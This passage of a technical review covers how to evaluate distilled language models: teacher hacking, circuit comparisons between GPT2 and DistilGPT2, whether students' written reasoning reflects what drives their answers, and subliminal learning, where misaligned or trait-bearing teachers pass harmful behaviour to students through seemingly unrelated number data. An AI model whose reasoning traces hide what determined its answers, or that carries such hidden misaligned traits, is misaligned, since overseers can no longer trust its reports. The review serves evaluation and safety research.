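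Fidelity seems to matter more on small datasets. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students that matched their teachers more closely also gained more from distillation, though agreement never reached 100%.

### Teacher hacking

Matching a teacher helps only as far as the teacher is right. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) makes this precise for squared error. If $t_0$ is the right output, $t$ the teacher's and $s$ the student's, then

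$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}(t_0-s)^2 = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}(t-s)^2 + \tfrac12\mathbb{E}(t_0-t)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-t)(t-s)\big].$$

Distillation reduces the first term on the right. The second term is the teacher's own error, and the third can be negative, which allows a student to have a lower error than its teacher. A student that copies its teacher perfectly also has the teacher's error, so a low distillation loss doesn't show that a student is good.

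*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "teacher hacking" for cases where a student keeps approaching its teacher while moving away from the truth. Suppose the right answer is 10, the teacher's answer is 11 and the student starts at 8. As the student moves towards 11, its true error falls until its answer reaches 10, then rises.

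To measure both distances, they treated a 3-billion-parameter model, the oracle, as the ground truth. They trained a teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million on some of the oracle's outputs, then distilled the teacher into the student on 200,000 summarisation prompts. They measured the student's KL divergence from the teacher and from the oracle on prompts held out from training. Ordinary overfitting would increase the distance from the teacher on those prompts.

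When training reused one fixed set of teacher responses for 50 passes, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. Both distances kept falling when every batch used fresh responses, whether the teacher or the student wrote them. One to three passes over fixed data did no harm.

The main cause seems to be repeated training on the same responses, rather than the student copying its teacher too well, as the name suggests. Students trained on fresh responses ended up closer to both the teacher and the oracle. The oracle is another model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would find the summaries worse.

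Writing fresh responses for half the training batches prevented hacking completely, and doing so for 10% was enough to stop the student's distance from the oracle rising. If fresh responses are impractical, a developer can use more varied prompts or collect two or three responses to each prompt. An inspector should ask how many times training repeated each response. Saved checkpoints also help, because the student's distance from the teacher followed a straight line on a log-log plot in runs without hacking and departed from that line when hacking occurred.

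A student that has overtaken its teacher can still get worse when it trains on fresh responses. In *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), a teacher scored students' own attempts at multi-step tasks, and the students learned from those scores. Between the best checkpoint and the last, success on tasks the teacher never solved fell by 27.4 points for a Qwen student and 22.1 for a Gemma student. Success on tasks the teacher always solved stayed near its peak. Picking the best checkpoint afterwards exaggerates any later fall, but it probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the two groups of tasks. Evaluators should therefore score students separately on the tasks the teacher fails.

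Developers also have a financial reason to reuse data. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) describes a method that collects the student's attempts and the teacher's guidance once, which takes about 22 GPU hours instead of 36 to 48. But any bad guidance then influences the student repeatedly.

High agreement with the teacher isn't a good target in itself. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), the student with the highest task success (0.539) had the lowest agreement with its teacher (0.573, against 0.625 to 0.781 for the others). That student also used about three times as many teacher tokens, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether disagreement helped.

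### Tracing one task through GPT2 and DistilGPT2

Haskins and Adams made the most detailed comparison so far of how a teacher and its student compute their answers. The teacher, GPT2, has 12 layers and the student, DistilGPT2, has 6, with 12 attention heads in each layer. The task is to continue a series such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2."

They extracted a circuit from each model using the 20% ablation threshold described in the first section, then applied the same threshold to the connections between components. The choice of threshold made little difference, as GPT2's circuit had 28 to 30 components at every threshold between 10% and 30%. They then compared attention patterns by hand to match heads that seemed to have the same function, and checked those functions with patching and probes.

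For example, GPT2's layer 4 and DistilGPT2's layer 2 each have a numeral-detection head, which makes each number in the series attend to earlier numbers. When Haskins and Adams copied activations at the number positions from an intact run into a scrambled one, the recovery was concentrated in these layers. One layer later, a probe read the numbers with about 73% accuracy in GPT2 and 95% in DistilGPT2. In the layer after that, its accuracy was 100% in both models.

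A second head, the numeral mover, carries the numbers to the final position, and a third, the successor head, promotes the next number. The table shows what each model loses when Haskins and Adams disable one of these heads. The last two columns convert the percentages into logits, using starting gaps of 6.12 for GPT2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT2.

| Head | GPT2, share lost | DistilGPT2, share lost | GPT2, logits lost | DistilGPT2, logits lost |
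|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-member detection | 27.8% | no match found | 1.7 | – |
| Numeral detection | 33.2% | 87.7% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Numeral mover | 41.6% | 72.8% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Successor | 34.9% | 77.6% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The probe results don't fit every label equally well. In GPT2, a probe predicted the next number with 75% accuracy at layer 8, and the successor head in layer 9 raised this to 94%. Earlier components must therefore supply much of the information about the next number. The similar-member head seems mainly to record the previous number, since a probe for repeated words did poorly in its layer.

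DistilGPT2's successor head is easier to interpret than GPT2's. Its top five tokens included the correct next number in 97% of examples and the last number given in only 4%, compared with 87% and 59% for GPT2's head. So distillation can make an individual component easier to interpret while changing the circuit around it.

Haskins and Adams also conclude that one MLP in DistilGPT2 combines the functions of two in GPT2, because its activations resemble both (similarities of 0.63 and 0.69). This is plausible, since the right number emerges at these layers in both models. But the similarities would be about the same if GPT2's two MLPs did nearly the same thing and the student kept one. Ablating GPT2's two MLPs separately and together would help distinguish these cases.

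Some of GPT2's components have no visible counterpart in DistilGPT2, including the similar-member head and an MLP that pushes GPT2 towards repeating the last number. Losing that MLP probably helped the student. But failing to find a match is weak evidence that the student lacks a function, because several heads could perform it together.

### How much more the student depends on each head

The percentages overstate the difference between the models, because DistilGPT2 starts with a smaller logit gap. Disabling the numeral mover head reduces the gap by about the same number of logits in both models. The percentages still matter, since a smaller reduction is enough to make a student with a small gap get the answer wrong, but they don't show that the student's head adds more to the gap than the teacher's does.

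Patching also pointed to a second head in layer 4 of GPT2, which Haskins and Adams think is a backup for numeral detection. If so, disabling only the first head understates how much GPT2 depends on numeral detection, and a fairer comparison would disable both.

Ablating a single component reduces the logit gap by an average of 3.1% in GPT2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT2, about four times as much, across all components and 384 examples. DistilGPT2's smaller number of components and smaller logit gap could explain much of this difference. Spreading the same work over half as many components doubles the average effect, and the smaller gap raises the percentages by another factor of about 1.6. Together, these give a ratio of a little over three. The comparison lacks a six-layer control model trained on the same text without a teacher, so it shows that these smaller students depend more on single components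 but doesn't establish that distillation is the cause.

The results for BERT and its student DistilBERT, which read text in both directions, are similar. Disabling the numeral-detection head reduced BERT's logit gap by 7% and DistilBERT's by 100%, and disabling the numeral mover reduced them by 11% and 44%. Haskins and Adams found no similar-member head in DistilBERT either. The last MLP, however, mattered more in the teacher. Disabling it reduced the logit gap by 77% in BERT and only 5% in DistilBERT, although the two MLPs' activations were very similar (0.93), which shows that components with similar activations can differ greatly in importance.

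But number series are a poor test for this pair. BERT's logit gap was only 1.17 and DistilBERT's was 0.49, so even a 100% loss is a small change in logits. In the larger sample, DistilBERT gave the wrong number a higher logit on average. Indirect object identification, the "Mary and John" task from the Mamba experiments, would have been a better choice because both models do much better at it.

### The alignment score

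Tracing circuits by hand takes too long for large models, so Haskins and Adams propose a score that software can calculate. The influence $I(c)$ of a component is the fall in the logit gap when they ablate it, divided by the largest such fall in the same model. They set negative values to zero. They then pair each teacher component $c$ with the student component of the same type that has the most similar activations, $\pi(c)$. If $S$ is that similarity and the teacher has $N$ components, the alignment score is

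$$A = \frac1N\sum_{c} S\big(c,\pi(c)\big)\,\Big(1-\big|I_T(c)-I_S(\pi(c))\big|\Big).$$

The numeral-detection and successor heads in the table can illustrate the score, assuming that the largest loss shown for each model is the largest for any of its components and that both pairs have a similarity of 0.9. The detection heads then have influences of 0.80 in GPT2 and 1.00 in DistilGPT2, so they contribute $0.9\times(1-0.20) = 0.72$. The successor heads have influences of 0.84 and 0.88, so they contribute $0.9\times(1-0.04) = 0.86$. The average is 0.79. In both cases DistilGPT2 loses more than twice as large a share of its gap as GPT2, but dividing by each model's own maximum hides most of that difference. Haskins and Adams sensibly recommend reporting the average damage from ablation alongside the score.

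A bigger problem is that all 156 of GPT2's heads and MLPs count equally, even those that do nothing for the task. If 150 of them had no influence in either model and a similarity of 0.98, while the six most important had no counterpart, the score would still be 0.94. Weighting each pair by the teacher's influence $I_T(c)$ would fix this.

The scores below come from 384 or 500 examples per task. The logit gaps come from separate runs on 100 examples, and a negative gap means the model gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one.

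| Pair | Task | Alignment | First model's gap | Second model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2, DistilGPT2 | Numerals | 0.945 | 6.11 | 3.75 |
| GPT2, DistilGPT2 | Number words | 0.940 | 3.81 | −1.64 |
| GPT2, DistilGPT2 | Indirect object | 0.918 | 3.26 | −0.29 |
| BERT, DistilBERT | Numerals | 0.887 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| BERT, DistilBERT | Indirect object | 0.880 | 5.27 | 3.69 |
| BERT, DistilBERT | Number words | 0.841 | −0.13 | −1.31 |
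| GPT2, DistilBERT (unrelated) | Numerals | 0.765 | 6.11 | 0.49 |

GPT2 and DistilBERT score 0.77, even though DistilBERT isn't GPT2's student and doesn't process text in the same direction. A real student's score of 0.84 is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. (The top scores, about 0.98, belong to Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron.) Each pair of matched components can add no more than its similarity to the score, so the average similarity between GPT2's and DistilBERT's matched components must be at least 0.77. Matching every component with its most similar partner probably inflates this average. Haskins and Adams lowered the score to about 0.2 by adding noise to DistilGPT2's activations, but the noise destroyed structure that any working model may have, so an unrelated model is a better baseline.

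DistilGPT2 scores 0.94 on number words although it prefers the wrong answer, so a high score doesn't mean that the student can do the task. The score also depends on the sample, as GPT2 and DistilGPT2 get 0.945 on numerals with 384 examples but 0.865 with 100. That difference is bigger than the one between the GPT2 and BERT pairs, and the published confidence intervals, about 0.001 either way, don't reflect it. However, the ranking of the three teacher–student pairs stayed the same under nine variants of the calculation, so the score may be useful for comparing students of one teacher on the same examples, with an unrelated model as a baseline.

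### Comparing attention when the parts don't line up

The alignment score compares activations coordinate by coordinate, so a student that had learned the same features along different directions could get a low score. Comparing attention patterns avoids this problem. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares them in GPT2 and DistilGPT2 and reports an average similarity of 0.894 between heads at the same relative depth, but only 0.631 between heads in layers with the same number. Matching layers by number therefore greatly exaggerates how much the student differs from its teacher. The 0.894 also needs a baseline from an unrelated model, because heads in different language models often share simple patterns, such as attending to the previous token.

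Many teachers and students have different numbers of attention heads or split text into different tokens. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) handles this by taking the 40 heads with the most causal effect in each model and adding up their attention over stretches of text, such as a sentence. The paper uses these totals to train a student to attend to the same text as its teacher. An inspector could also use them to compare two finished models, although the totals don't show what each head does.

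### What reasoning distillation adds

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) used a crosscoder, the joint dictionary described in the last section, to compare each of three Qwen models with the version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written solutions. The comparison shows what distillation changed in the student. Haskins and Adams cite the study as showing that a student can match its teacher's predictions by different means, but it does not compare the students with R1, their teacher.

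The crosscoder has 32,768 features, each with one direction in the base model and one in the distilled model. If the directions have lengths $d_B$ and $d_D$, the ratio

$$\frac{d_D}{d_B+d_D}$$

is 0.5 for a feature that both models share equally and close to 1 for one that is nearly unique to the distilled model. Most features were near 0.5. Among the most distinctive features of the distilled models were some for self-correction, often at the word "wait", and some for checking a calculation. The 14-billion-parameter model seemed to have more unique features than the smaller two.

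When Baek and Tegmark switched off features that fired on words such as "wait" and "therefore", the probability of those words fell a lot in the distilled models and hardly changed in the base models. Some of that difference arises because they switched off only features with a ratio above 0.5. These features have longer directions in the distilled model, so removing them changes that model's activations more. Subtracting vectors of equal length from both models' activations would be a fairer test.

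The steering results are more convincing. Adding one feature's direction made a distilled model generate very long reasoning about "What is 5-1?", and adding another made it solve a simple number series with much less checking. So the features affect more than a single word. However, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that many SAE "reasoning" features respond to a few cue words inserted into ordinary text. An inspector should test whether a feature responds to such insertions before labelling it "self-reflection".

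Kim and colleagues compared students of slightly different teachers. They blended the weights of a reasoning model and an ordinary one in six proportions, and trained small students on each blend's solutions. They froze the students' original weights and trained only a small added update. As the blend shifted towards the ordinary model, the teacher abruptly stopped writing out its reasoning, and the direction of the students' updates changed most at around the same point.

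Before that point, the updates shared roughly 5 to 8 of their 16 directions. Removing the shared directions reduced the use of words such as "wait" and "recheck" to between 0.2% and 10% of their former rate. But this clearly worked better than removing the update's strongest components in only four of the nine teacher–student combinations. The teachers' solutions also got much shorter at the same point, so the shared directions may partly encode solution length.

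### Does reliance on fewer components cause failures?

Haskins and Adams conclude that students that rely on fewer components are less robust to unfamiliar inputs, but they tested only ablation. They also cite earlier findings that distilled models perform worse on such inputs, but those findings don't show that relying on fewer components is the cause.

A student's reliance on fewer components matters more if the teacher's backup components fail on different inputs. Suppose GPT2 has two heads that can each detect numbers, and each fails on 10% of unfamiliar inputs. If the failures are independent, both heads fail on only 1% of those inputs, while a student with one such head fails on 10%. But two heads that do the same job with the same inputs may well fail together, in which case the teacher does no better than the student.

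To test this, a researcher would need several students of the same size and ordinary accuracy that differ in how widely they spread the work. If $d_i$ is the damage from ablating component $i$, counting only ablations that do harm, the effective number of components is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i d_i\big)^2}{\sum_i d_i^2},$$

which is 10 when ten components matter equally and close to 1 when a single one dominates. Randomly disabling heads during training might produce students with higher values. The researcher would then test them all on longer series, steps of two or unfamiliar filler words. If reliance is the cause, students with a low $n_{\text{eff}}$ should fail more often.

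A correlation wouldn't be enough, because whatever spreads the computation across heads might also improve the student in other ways. On inputs where the student fails, the researcher should replace the critical head's activations with those from a familiar version of the same series. If this restores the right answer, the failure probably went through that head. Disabling the teacher's backup heads should then make the teacher fail on the same inputs.

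No one seems to have done this. The closest evidence comes from replacing numerals with number words. GPT2 kept 62% of its logit gap, while DistilGPT2 gave the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one. The theory predicts this result, but DistilGPT2 may never have learned to continue a series of number words, and Haskins and Adams didn't trace the failure to a particular head.

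## Judging whether a student's written reasoning is evidence

Many distilled models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or trace, before they answer. Reading a trace takes far less work than finding a circuit, so evaluators often use it to judge how a model reached its answer. This is risky with a student because it was trained to write text like its teacher's, whether or not it uses that text to reach its answer. An evaluator has to test separately whether the trace affects the answer, whether its steps are true, and whether it includes what influenced the model. One test can't replace another, since an answer can depend on false steps and a trace can leave out what determined the answer even if every step is true.

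### Truncating the trace

The simplest test is to stop the trace early, make the model answer, and compare that answer with its final one. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to eight models on multiple-choice questions. Students of DeepSeek-R1 changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The students often corrected mistakes this way, which is good evidence that they use their reasoning.

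But we would also see roughly 65% if the initial answers were guesses, since a random guess differs from the final answer 75% of the time with four options and 50% with two. The students started out much less certain than the other models, so the result shows that they depend on the trace, but not that the trace is a sound argument. Confidence in the final answer often jumped at the last step, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues take as a sign that the whole trace was necessary. But the last step may state the answer for the model to copy. An evaluator can check this by deleting the earlier steps and seeing whether the answer stays the same.

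Other results are less favourable to the students. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that three R1-distilled models did better on tasks, but the causal link between their reasoning and their answers was no stronger than instruction tuning produces. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, truncated the traces of Qwen3-8B on medical exam questions before and after distillation. After distillation, the probability that the model gave its eventual answer before any reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and the average step at which it settled on that answer rose from 1.35 to 1.69. So distillation made the answer depend more on the trace, which counts against the idea that the student only learned to add reasoning to an answer it had already chosen. But the student's traces averaged seven steps, so most of the text still came after it had settled on an answer.

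### Finding where refusal begins

Another test fixes the whole trace and samples the final answer several times. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ran this test on 2,446 harmful and borderline requests. Each model wrote five traces per request and five answers per trace, and a judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table shows the average standard deviation of those scores.

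| Model | Only the request fixed | Request and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B (also distilled) | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reinforcement learning) | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages exaggerate the effect of the trace, because a standard deviation tends to be smaller when computed from 5 answers than from 25. Suppose one answer in 25 scores 1 by chance and the rest score 0. The standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 answers, but its average over the five traces is only 0.08. Unbiased variances don't have this problem. On some requests, though, the effect is clear. When asked to explain identity theft, R1-Distill-Llama-8B always complied after two of its traces and always refused after the other three.

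A trace that ends with "I must refuse" will produce a refusal even if the reasons before it had no effect. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore kept only the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. They did this for 32 requests per model, chosen because the outcome depended heavily on the trace. The first sentence often settled the outcome in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while the outcome was determined more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

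When the trace opened with the model trying to work out how someone might commit identity theft, R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied (an average score of 0.98 over 15 runs). When it opened by noting that someone was asking how to do so, the model always refused. The same openings gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe such openings as semantically similar, but in most of their examples, the model tends to refuse when the opening mentions a person making a request and comply when it treats the task as the model's own. An evaluator who read the later paragraphs as the model weighing reasons would misunderstand how it responds to these requests.

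They suggest that distillation may teach students to write text that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully function as deliberation. The comparison with GPT-OSS-20B can't establish this, because that model is larger and was trained explicitly to reason about safety policies. The openings may work in both students because they share a teacher, but other models might react the same way. Testing the openings on Llama and Qwen models that were never trained on R1's traces would help show whether the shared teacher is the reason.

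Evaluators should also repeat refusal tests if a developer shortens the traces. Zeng, Chen and colleagues found in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) that one method of shortening traces cut Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8%.

### Auditing the steps

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether each step was true. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to medical questions and tested it on 1,273 exam questions. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged the truth of each step without seeing the rest of the trace.

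| | Before distillation | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | – |
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Wrong steps, judge sees the correct answer | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong steps, judge doesn't see it (500 questions) | 28.8% | 46.2% | – |
| Wrong steps, both models' answers correct | 22.1% | 37.5% | – |
| Wrong steps, clinician (150 steps in all) | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

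Accuracy can rise while the steps get worse because a multiple-choice answer tests little of the trace. The share of sampled answers that were correct rose by only 4.7 points. Voting magnified this gain, since the correct option had previously come second on 123 of the 159 questions that the vote newly got right.

The decline also looks worse in the error rate than in the step counts. Judging by the published totals, wrong steps rose from about 2.4 to 3.2 per trace, while correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2. More than half of the increase in the error rate comes from the drop in correct steps, so an audit should report both counts.

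The auditor shouldn't see the correct answer, because a sensible hypothesis can look wrong to someone who knows it leads to a different option. When the answer was visible, errors in steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. When it was hidden, on the smaller sample, they rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the paired difference was no longer significant. The overall decline remained when the answer was hidden.

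### What could explain the extra errors

Errors by the automated judge probably don't explain the decline. The decline remained when Jiang and colleagues rewrote the original model's steps as prose and the student's as an outline, so style alone doesn't account for it. Two other judges also found a decline, but they returned no verdict on more than half the steps. If those steps all count as correct, the differences shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points. The clinician's audit is more valuable but small. If it covered about 50 steps per model, the 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points. The direction of the change is therefore much better supported than its size.

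Low capacity alone can't be the cause, since the model was the same size before and after, but it may still contribute. Error rates rose less in larger students, from 31.5% to 37.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 22.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-32B. Mistral-7B, which started with far more errors, improved from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable student learns to make specialist claims without the knowledge to get them right, while a weak one can still gain basic competence. On this view, imitation and limited capacity both contribute to the errors.

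Data selection is harder to rule out. The training set kept teacher solutions with correct answers, even if some of their steps were wrong. But only 17.3% of the teacher's steps on the test questions were wrong, so copying its mistakes can't easily explain the student's error rate of 50.3%. A student trained on a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, had an error rate of 41.1%. Jiang and colleagues infer that fine-tuning in general isn't the cause, but both students imitated another model. The missing control is again a student trained on its own correct traces.

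The problem may not extend far beyond medicine. Errors did not clearly increase on school science questions, where the reasoning is short and closely tied to the answer. They rose from 6.7% to 11.3% on GSM8K maths problems, but the teacher's steps there were already worse than the original student's.

### Comparing effort with the base model

We might expect a student that uses its reasoning to reason longer about harder problems. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of 14 models' reasoning with the time people took on the same arithmetic, logic and commonsense problems. The correlation between the logarithms of length and time averaged 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its six students and 0.53 for six instruction-tuned baselines. But the students were more accurate than the baselines, at 90.0% against 85.7%.

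Hu and colleagues conclude that students copy the length of their teacher's reasoning without its function, multiplying the baseline's effort by about 2.44 however hard the problem is. But the multiplier can't explain the lower correlation. If the baseline uses $C$ tokens on a problem, a student that followed this rule would use $2.44C$, and

$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log 2.44 + \log C.$$

Adding a constant leaves a correlation unchanged, so the student would match human effort exactly as well as its baseline does. The 2.44 figure comes from a line fitted to six pairs of models, using each model's average tokens divided by its accuracy, so it can't show how a student divides its effort between problems.

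As in Kini and colleagues' comparison, the baselines aren't always the students' parents. Hu and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions, and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares the 7B student with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, although Yamaguchi and colleagues list the student's parent as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A fair comparison should also sample several traces per problem. Hu and colleagues always took the most probable token, which can make a model repeat itself and lengthen a trace for reasons unrelated to the problem's difficulty.

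These results are a good reason not to treat a long trace as a sign of careful thought. They are weaker evidence that students don't use their reasoning, since a student could use its reasoning well even if the problems that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for people.

An evaluator who has the teacher and the original student can also check which sentences of the distilled student's trace probably came from the teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) does this by calculating how probable each sentence is under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. Deleting the sentences that probably came from the teacher would then test whether the answer depends on them. There is also slight evidence that distillation may pass on more than wording. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), it raised the correlation between a student's and its teacher's attention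 to the sentences of a trace from 0.70 to 0.78 on one test and from 0.67 to 0.71 on another.

### Training traces written with the answer in view

When a teacher model can't solve a problem, some developers show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that reaches it. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues measured the harm this does. They had Qwen3-8B write reasoning traces for 935 maths problems, with and without the answer shown. They kept only traces with correct answers and trained a copy of the model on each set.

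| Training traces | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 95.2% |
| Answer not shown | 95.1% |
| Answer shown, model told to reach it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, model told to derive it first | 90.7% |

Training students on traces written towards a known answer lowered their scores by 16.2 points, and by 27.2 on harder competition problems. Capacity can't explain the drop, since the teacher and students were the same model, and neither can the choice of problems. Shortening the other traces to the same length did not lower scores. With traces from two unrelated teachers, the drops were 14.8 and 10.2 points.

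Traces written towards a known answer stated it in their first fifth 47.4% of the time, against 26.6% for the others. Lee and colleagues trained a student on only these early-answer traces, and it scored 64.2%. Deleting the line in each trace that first gave the answer raised the score to 88.8%. So students learn from how a trace reaches its answer as well as from its general form, and they can pick up bad habits. Failure to finish also accounted for part of the lower score. The student trained on traces written towards known answers gave no usable answer on 7.4% of problems, against 0.4% for the other student.

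An evaluator should therefore ask how the developer produced the training traces, and measure how early the answer appears in them. An early answer in a single trace proves little, since a quarter of untainted traces also have one. Multiple-choice tests won't reveal the damage, because Lee and colleagues found no drop in scores on MMLU or GPQA-Diamond.

### Changing the evidence

A trace can affect the answer and still omit what determined it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option, and examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. In the smaller R1 students, traces that never mentioned using the hint often still guided the model towards the hinted answer, so they would pass a truncation test. To find out whether traces mention such influences, an evaluator has to add one to the question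 and check whether it appears in the trace as a reason for the answer.

For a model that answers from documents, the evaluator can change a fact in the document and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, did this with questions about scientific papers. They distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student by having a teacher correct the student's own text. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 52.4% on the original papers but fell from 44.5% to 39.2% on the edited ones. Among questions it had answered correctly from the original paper, the student kept the old answer after the edit 35.8% of the time, up from 20.1% before distillation. A student trained on the teacher's traces instead kept the old answer 29.6% of the time.

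The increase was about 20 points on questions where the student had strongly favoured the original answer without seeing the paper, and about 5 points on questions where its preference was weakest. This suggests that the student was partly answering from memory. The share of the student's relevant claims that the paper supported fell from 69.8% to 57.0%.

Distillation doesn't have to have this effect. When Xu, Zhao and colleagues showed the teacher, but not the student, which passage contained the answer, the student kept the old answer only 14.8% of the time, less than before distillation. Its accuracy on the original papers rose to 60.6%, and the paper supported 76.0% of its claims. This method requires people to mark the relevant passages in the training data, but the results show that a student can learn to rely on evidence as well as to write as if it does.

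## Checking for traits passed on through teacher-generated data

A student can pick up a trait from its teacher even when the training text seems unrelated to that trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Reading the training data won't reveal it, so an evaluator has to know when it is likely and which tests can detect it.

### The number-sequence experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. In their main experiment, they give one copy of a model, the teacher, a system prompt stating that it loves owls, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then filter out any reference to the trait and train a second copy, the student, on the remaining sequences without the prompt. After training, the student names the owl as its favourite animal more often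 than before.

The basic control is a student trained on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt, because training on any numbers could change a model's answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes another control, in which Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's responses. Much less of the trait then reached GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal in that model lay mostly in how the numbers followed one another rather than in how often particular numbers appeared.

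The misalignment version replaces the owl-loving teacher with one that gives harmful answers. Nature Asia's Japanese press notice (2026) reports that this teacher's students also produced harmful answers, even though the filter had removed numbers with negative associations. According to the notice, the effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

Some traits transfer much more strongly than others. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that named the wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. Liu, Dong and colleagues repeated the misalignment version of the experiment on the same model in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) and classified 29.55% of the student's valid answers as misaligned.

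### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that start from the same weights. Its core takes only a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared weights and $f_\theta(x)$ a model's outputs on input $x$. The teacher takes a small step $\varepsilon\Delta_T$ that lowers its own training loss $L_T$, so $\Delta_T = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs shift by about $\varepsilon J\Delta_T$. The student then takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

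$$\Delta_S = -\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_T}(x)\rVert^2\Big|_{\theta_0} \approx \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[J^{\top}J]\,\Delta_T.$$

Multiplying by the teacher's update gives

$$\Delta_T^{\top}\Delta_S \approx \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

An average of squares can't be negative, so to first order the student can't move against the teacher's update. Since $\Delta_T$ points down the slope of $L_T$, the student's step can't raise the teacher's training loss either. This is true for any inputs, including numbers and random noise. The argument also works for KL divergence, which puts another matrix between $J^{\top}$ and $J$, but the result still can't be negative.

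The theorem does not guarantee that a given trait will transfer. For example, suppose a model has two weights and output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the teacher's update is $(1, 2)$. On the input $(1,-1)$, the teacher's output changes by $-1$, so a student trained on this input moves in the direction $(-1, 1)$. The inner product with the teacher's update is $-1+2=1$, consistent with the theorem, but the student's first weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's. As a result, on the input $(1,0)$ the teacher's output rises while the student's falls.

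The theorem also covers only a single small step of plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser in most of these experiments, rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can change the sign of the inner product. The theorem assumes that the teacher acquired its trait by changing its weights, but the owl teacher has the same weights as its student and differs only in its prompt.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the result holds over many training steps. They gave a small image classifier three extra outputs unrelated to its ten digit classes. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise. Over 100 runs, the student still classified an average of 55.28% of real digits correctly.

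The student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component whenever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10.14%, about chance, but the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before. So a very weak alignment, repeated over many steps, produced the whole effect. This evidence is convincing for a small classifier, but language models have many more weights and usually learn from sampled words.

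### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested whether a teacher and student need the same starting point for a trait to pass between them. They used small language models with known differences in pretraining, and trained students on numbers generated by teachers with a preference for a particular animal. The table gives the share of runs in which the student was more likely than every control student to choose the teacher's animal. The gains are in percentage points and cover only those runs.

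| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
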